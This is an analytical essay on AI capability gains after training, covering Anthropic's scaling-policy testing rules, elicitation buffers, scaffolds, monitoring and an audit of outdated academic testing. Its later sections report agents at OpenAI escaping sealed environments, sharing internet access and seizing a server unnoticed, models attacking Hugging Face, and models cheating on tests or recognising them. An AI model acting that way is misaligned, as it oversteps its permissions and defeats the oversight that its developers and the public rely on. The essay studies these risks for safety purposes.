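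Three days matter very little, but by Davidson and colleagues' estimates, either of the missing techniques could be worth more than the whole sixfold buffer on some benchmarks. Those estimates come from older models and mostly from maths, so they don't show that Anthropic's results were wrong by that much, but they do show that leaving out existing techniques can use up a buffer before any new technique appears.

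Anthropic said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An outside critic found this hard to reconcile with the admission about missing techniques. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update then explained more precisely that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them past. The critic already agreed with the second point.

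The employee's reply is reasonable for a model that fails badly at a dangerous task. If it can't manage the first few steps, even a large gain may leave it well short of the threshold. But the distance to the threshold was estimated from tests that had missed some of the model's ability, and Anthropic had just said that it couldn't predict such distances with confidence. The argument also gets weaker as new models come closer to a threshold.

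The 2024 version extended the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. A longer interval lets more new techniques accumulate between tests, but a rushed test may miss techniques that already exist. I think the lack of step-by-step prompts in Anthropic's tests is a fair argument for the longer interval, provided the company uses the extra time for elicitation.

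Critics noticed that the wording was also looser. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model was due for full testing, but did not say how often. An outside reader suggested that the six months now ran to the start of the tests, while the old three months had run to their completion. Since Anthropic aimed to finish testing within about a month, completed rounds could be around seven months apart.

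Another objection was that Anthropic had replaced precise rules with descriptions it could interpret later. It did so with the buffer and the 1% rule. But the first version was less precise than it looked, because its autonomy threshold was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that Anthropic had described as placeholders.

### An allowance for "surprising advances"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) details the 2024 testing rules, which stayed in force until early 2026. Anthropic would fully test a model if its effective compute on relevant tasks had grown at least fourfold since the last full round of testing, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. It counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

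After testing, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could also test again before the usual fourfold increase in training.

Anthropic defined "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group without secret information or much custom infrastructure. It left some safety margin in case someone stole the model, or altered it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, in the months after the tests. It also promised informal forecasts of how far elicitation might improve before the next round of tests, but warned that this was very hard to estimate.

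The rules on elicitation required testers to assume that attackers could get past the model's safeguards or steal its weights. Testers therefore worked with versions that lacked safety training, and considered what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. METR's results on base models support that minimum requirement.

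These rules covered foreseeable gains fairly well but left out most unforeseeable ones. The forecast should include a scaffold that is likely to improve a little by next spring. But something like reasoning training would have been a surprising advance if outsiders had discovered it and applied it to a finished model. A numerical buffer covers surprises up to its own size, even when they come from techniques nobody has invented yet. With the 2024 wording, Anthropic gave up that protection in return for a claim it could defend.

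### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that fixed thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

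A developer can keep a model a factor of six below a threshold only if it can tell where the threshold is, and Anthropic could not tell which side some of its models were on. In those cases it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, as it had in May 2025 when it first activated its level 3 protections. The same difficulty was appearing in assessments of AI research ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

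The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July 2026 has no fixed testing interval and no stated buffer. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some it uses only internally. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed.

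| | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When tests fall due | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold increase, or after six months of enhancements | No fixed interval; a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Elicitation | Best known techniques, up to 1% of training cost | Enough to match realistic attackers | No set standard |
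| Buffer | 6 times effective compute | "Sufficiently" far below the threshold, with informal forecasts | None specified |

The Risk Reports keep part of the old calendar rule, because Anthropic has to look again at models already in use. But the policy doesn't require it to retest each older model with the newest scaffolds, so a new report could include an old result without anyone having checked whether elicitation had improved. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

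The consequences of a bad result are also less certain. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, though it may still choose to pause at other times. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes.

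There is a case for Anthropic's approach. Outsiders could never check the sixfold buffer, and in at least one area the company hadn't tried to establish it. Readers may learn more about the real risk from a detailed report than from a number that nobody can measure. But with a fixed interval, Anthropic's staff could tell when they had missed a test, and the three-day delay of 2024 came to light because there was a deadline.

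Anthropic has also begun to use delays as a safety buffer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to work on safeguards. These delays give testers more time to find out what a model can do, but they don't keep its capabilities a set distance below a threshold.

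### Other developers and the EU

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's soon after its first version, but their original testing intervals were quite different. OpenAI's draft of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A sixfold interval would have used up all of Anthropic's 2023 buffer before the next test. The numbers are so far apart that the companies were probably relying more on judgement than on measured gains.

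OpenAI and Google DeepMind both moved towards more flexible rules in 2025. OpenAI's revised framework tied testing mainly to planned releases and significant changes, and asked testers to use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind planned to set alert levels that would warn of a dangerous capability before the next round of tests, and to test more often if progress made its buffer look too small. When OpenAI tested Astra in August 2026, it acted because it could no longer rule out the Critical level. This is close to Anthropic's 2024 rule, which treated a model as having crossed the threshold when it was uncertain whether it had. Neither approach guarantees that a measured buffer remains below the threshold when the developer acts.

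The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more explicit about the need for a margin. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to leave a safety margin that accounts for possible improvements after testing, but they choose its size. They also agree to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, including scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and larger token budgets.

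Signatories must update their risk assessment if further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer materially change what a model can do. For their most capable models, they must generally send regulators an updated report at least every six months, the same interval Anthropic chose in 2024.

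## If a model becomes dangerous after training, does any warning remain?

Some warning can remain, as long as the developer still runs the model on its own computers and keeps testing it. A new ability might first appear in a retest, in a customer's account or in a clumsy attack that fails. But it might also first appear in a successful attack, and if the weights are public by then, the developer can't withdraw the model.

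### Will anyone get to practise?

Researchers disagree about whether people will be able to learn from dangerous AI systems before building one whose failure they can't recover from. Some expect developers to get only one attempt at a system capable of taking control away from people. A failure might leave nobody able to correct it, and safety methods that worked on weaker systems could fail on the first one with a real chance of escaping. Others expect a long run of weaker systems whose failures are survivable and show developers what to fix.

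Reliable warning signals during training would be useful whoever is right, because they would at least identify the critical system. Capability gains after training make those signals less reliable, but people have found reasons for both hope and alarm in these gains.

On the hopeful reading, an old model in a new scaffold is one of the better ways for a dangerous system to arrive, because deployment provides warning that training did not. People have used the same weights for months, so the developer has seen a lot of the model's behaviour. Much of the new ability comes from prompts, tools and written plans, which people can read. Builders also tend to improve scaffolds gradually, so an unreliable agent usually exists before a reliable one. Someone will often build a complicated scaffold that does a task passably before any company trains a model to do it well.

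Pessimists argue that the first to find an improvement may be an attacker, who will keep it secret, or one of the developer's own agents. A technique that works on one model may work on many, so several dangerous systems could appear at once. Nobody can recall published weights. Pessimists also doubt that scaffolds will stay readable, because developers can train a model on long tasks until it plans without a scaffold. Some add that a warning is useless without a workable plan for responding to it. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 show that a developer may slow down when its tests look bad, but the pauses lasted only weeks.

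The two sides also expect different first failures. Hacking produces many small incidents, so a company can learn from one before the next, but the first successful use of a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. A model with hostile aims might behave well while it is too weak to succeed, in which case months of good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do with a better scaffold.

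### Small steps or one large one?

The hopeful reading needs improvements to come in steps small enough for people to react. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, worked out what fixed weights do and don't guarantee about this. They consider a programming agent that revises its work in rounds. Let V be the quality of a draft, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η_t be the gain in round t. The weights are W, and V\*(W) is the best quality that any scaffold the model can build will reach with those weights. If the first draft is z₀, the gains satisfy

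η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V\*(W) − V(z₀).

Gains with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero, so the agent can't keep improving at a steady rate forever. But the formula limits only the total. If quality starts at 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.9, the agent could reach the ceiling in one gain of 0.6 or in twenty gains of 0.03, which would give a developer many more chances to notice.

An agent could become much more capable by changing its own scaffold. In an example from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, an agent writes a script to run tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then check fixes it couldn't check before, although its weights are the same. The researchers therefore argue that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

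The researchers, who work at the company OnCorps, assume that the ceiling V\*(W) exists and that a rewritten scaffold can let the agent solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. They propose testing the second assumption by holding the model fixed, adding scaffold features one at a time and counting how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many tries, but they haven't run this experiment. They did find that agents changed less and less code with each commit across 401 real programming sessions. Programmers working before AI tools showed the same pattern, so it's unclear from this data whether the fixed weights were the cause.

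Earlier results include both small and large steps. Claude Code did no better than a plain loop in METR's tests, while the Naptime scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on one kind of software flaw. A developer therefore has no good reason to count on small steps.

### Older agents as a preview of newer models

A well-scaffolded older model might show in advance what the next model will do. The best support for this idea is AISI's comparison on SWE-bench, where new models in a minimal scaffold had historically performed worse than the previous generation's best agent.

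In a hypothetical example, last year's model solves 30% of a set of tasks in a plain loop and 55% in the best scaffold. This year's model solves 50% in the plain loop, so last year's best agent already showed roughly what the new model can do before it gets a better scaffold. With a good scaffold, the new model then solves 75%. Last year's agent didn't show the 20 points of capability above its own 55%.

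An old agent therefore previews what the new model can do when it arrives, but not what it will be able to do after a year of further work. That could still help a developer whose safeguards take months to prepare. The preview works best if the old agent can reach the dangerous level of capability, because people then encounter the danger in a system they already understand.

The preview also depends on someone having built a good scaffold. Many teams competed on SWE-bench, but few people publish scaffolds for designing pathogens or attacking power stations. In those fields the old model's best public agent may be hardly better than the bare model, and so give little advance notice. If the narrowing gap on SWE-bench closes completely, each new model will match the best old agent from the day it appears.

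Some techniques can't be previewed on a weaker model because they only work with a stronger one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite step-by-step prompting and an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more structured alternatives with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one.

Developers already use old models as a reference for new ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores below an older one that it had judged safe enough to release. If the older model later turned out to be more dangerous than the developer had thought, the developer would need to reassess every model it had cleared by that comparison. This is a good reason to keep studying a model after its successor comes out.

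Closed models may also give warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. If someone discovers a dangerous use of a closed model in that time and tells other developers, those developers can test for it before publishing weights of similar capability. But four months is short, and because it's an average for general capability, the lag in one dangerous skill could be much shorter or longer.

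### Who gets there first?

Many organisations can afford to improve a leading model, though very few can afford to train one. Davidson and colleagues point out that rules aimed at large training runs would therefore miss most post-training enhancements. They also list as an open question who discovered the important past enhancements and what resources it took. Without an answer, it's hard to estimate the chance that an attacker will discover a new one first.

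There are fewer attackers than researchers, but they look for different things. A researcher who finds a general improvement usually publishes it, but a criminal who adapts it to one bank's software may be the only person who has tried this, and has no reason to publish the result.

The developer's own agents can work with a model even earlier, before any customer does. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes how discoveries spread among agents at OpenAI in 2026. Each agent was supposed to work in a sealed environment. One tried to hack a server and failed, but found that it could post messages there. Other agents found the messages and began to reply. On 26 May an agent worked out how to reach the internet and shared the method with the rest.

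For more than a month, OpenAI's staff didn't realise anything was wrong. On 26 June an agent took full control of the server, and about a week later the agents' activity crashed it, which alerted the staff.

None of this shows that the agents made themselves more capable in the sense that a capability threshold measures. But a better scaffold could spread the same way, from the agent that discovers it to all the others, before a person has looked at it. These events also happened before public release, which is a problem for anyone relying on deployment to provide the warning. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests.

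It is reasonable to worry that a simple, general technique will make many models more capable at once. Step-by-step prompting, for example, helped large models from several companies. Elaborate scaffolds transfer less well, and some of those described earlier helped one model but made another worse. An attacker who has tuned a scaffold for one model may have to redo much of the tuning for each new model.

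### Who would notice?

The developer is in the best position to notice that a model has become dangerous, if it keeps checking the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, recommends the regular retesting described earlier, which works only while the model stays secure on the developer's own servers.

The time between tests delays any warning. Suppose a developer tests every six months and each round takes a month. If a new technique is published at a random time, the next round will begin three months later on average, and the results will arrive a month after that. In the worst case, the results will arrive seven months after publication. Anyone who reads about the technique can use it straight away.

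Monitoring can cover some of that time. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers examine their models' API inputs and outputs, then restrict features or slow access when a customer seems to be building something dangerous. They think developers who do this well may need smaller safety buffers. METR notes that many developers' policies also commit them to stopping deployment of a model if a dangerous capability emerges before adequate safeguards are ready.

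Monitoring shows a developer how people use a model, but not everything the model can do. An attacker can hide a harmful job by splitting it into harmless-looking requests or spreading it over several accounts. Ordinary users are more forthcoming, and their reports and published projects have often revealed what a model was good for. But they mostly report what they were trying to do, and few are trying to build weapons.

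Outside testers could catch what the developer overlooks, but in July 2026 they were struggling to keep up. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now had days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several groups often shared one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. A group that reaches its cap can't try the long runs and repeated attempts that have produced some of the largest gains.

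The tests have also become harder to build. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a harder hacking benchmark based on unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that one such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them. He said several of the testers' problems arise because developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

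Government testers face limits too. AISI acknowledges that its own results may generally underestimate the ceiling of what models can do.

### How far behind is published research?

Academic researchers might also notice a new ability, since thousands of them test AI models each year. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how current those tests are. They started with 112,303 records of papers from 2022 to early 2026, and used a language model to pick out 18,574 that tested a named model on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, programming, education and science. They then compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time, using scores on Epoch AI's index.

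The median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that pace the typical paper tested a model about nine months behind the best one. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the strongest model was GPT-3.5, an older model, or an unspecified "ChatGPT" that the audit treated as GPT-3.5.

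The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test date. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowered it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Researchers who report their dates may be more careful in other ways, so this figure may not apply to the other papers.

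For warnings, the missing details about elicitation may matter more than the age of the models. Among papers whose full text was available to the audit, only 21.2% of those testing a model with optional reasoning reported whether it was switched on, and only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools reported whether it had any. Small handicaps compound. If nine independent choices each keep 90% of a model's performance, the tester sees 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what the model can do. Yet about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general.

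The audit covers applied research, not tests for dangerous capabilities, so it isn't evidence that AISI or METR is nine months behind. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any tests to see whether a newer model would have changed the results. The audit does suggest that a developer or government shouldn't wait for the academic literature to report a dangerous ability, because by the time a typical paper appears, people have been using better models, often with better tools, for months.

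### Abilities that came to light late

Documented cases of a dangerous ability being discovered after release are rare, and the clearest ones involve hacking. GPT-4 Turbo was already on sale when outsiders used the Naptime scaffold to show how well it could exploit certain flaws. This fits the objection closely, because their scaffold improved a model whose weights were finished. But they found the ability on a benchmark, and nobody was harmed.

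In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more serious case, in which attackers, possibly backed by a state, had used Claude Code in a large hacking campaign. By Anthropic's account, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and extracting data. The attackers mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools, along with software that let several copies of Claude operate them.

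Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. Two weeks later it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system card in which its testers judged that the model couldn't conduct mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. The attackers must have used an older model, which was probably weaker. Anthropic may have known about the attack when it wrote the card and judged that the attack was neither autonomous nor advanced enough to count. Even so, the tests seem to have focused on difficult hacking, while the attackers got a lot done by running ordinary tools quickly and at scale.

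This case supports both readings. Attackers found the dangerous use, as pessimists expect. But Anthropic, which was running the model on its own service, noticed the campaign and learned from it, and the damage was limited enough for others to learn from it too. The ingredients were also available to testers, who would have needed only Claude Code, public hacking tools and the idea of combining them.

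Astra is a partial example from inside a company. Internal work on the model was already under way when OpenAI's tests showed cause for alarm, but the ability came from training, and OpenAI recognised it before public release.

In other incidents, developers were surprised mainly by what a model did with abilities they were already testing. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model carried out the July attack on Hugging Face after OpenAI gave them a hacking challenge. OpenAI was looking for hacking ability, but it had not expected the models to attack a real company.

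| Case | What came as a surprise | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo in the Naptime scaffold | Ability | Outsiders tested it after release |
| Hacking campaign with Claude Code | Mostly ability, at least to outsiders | Anthropic detected the attackers |
| Astra | Ability gained in training | OpenAI tested it during internal work |
| OpenAI agents exchanging messages | Mostly behaviour | The agents crashed a server |
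| Attack on Hugging Face | Mostly behaviour | The models broke into a real company |

Better elicitation would have helped with the first two cases but might have done little about the last two, because a developer can know that a model is able to break into a server and still be wrong about when it will try. The two kinds of case can overlap, though. OpenAI's agents got further together than a test of a single agent would have shown, so part of what looked like unexpected behaviour may have been an ability that only a group of agents had.
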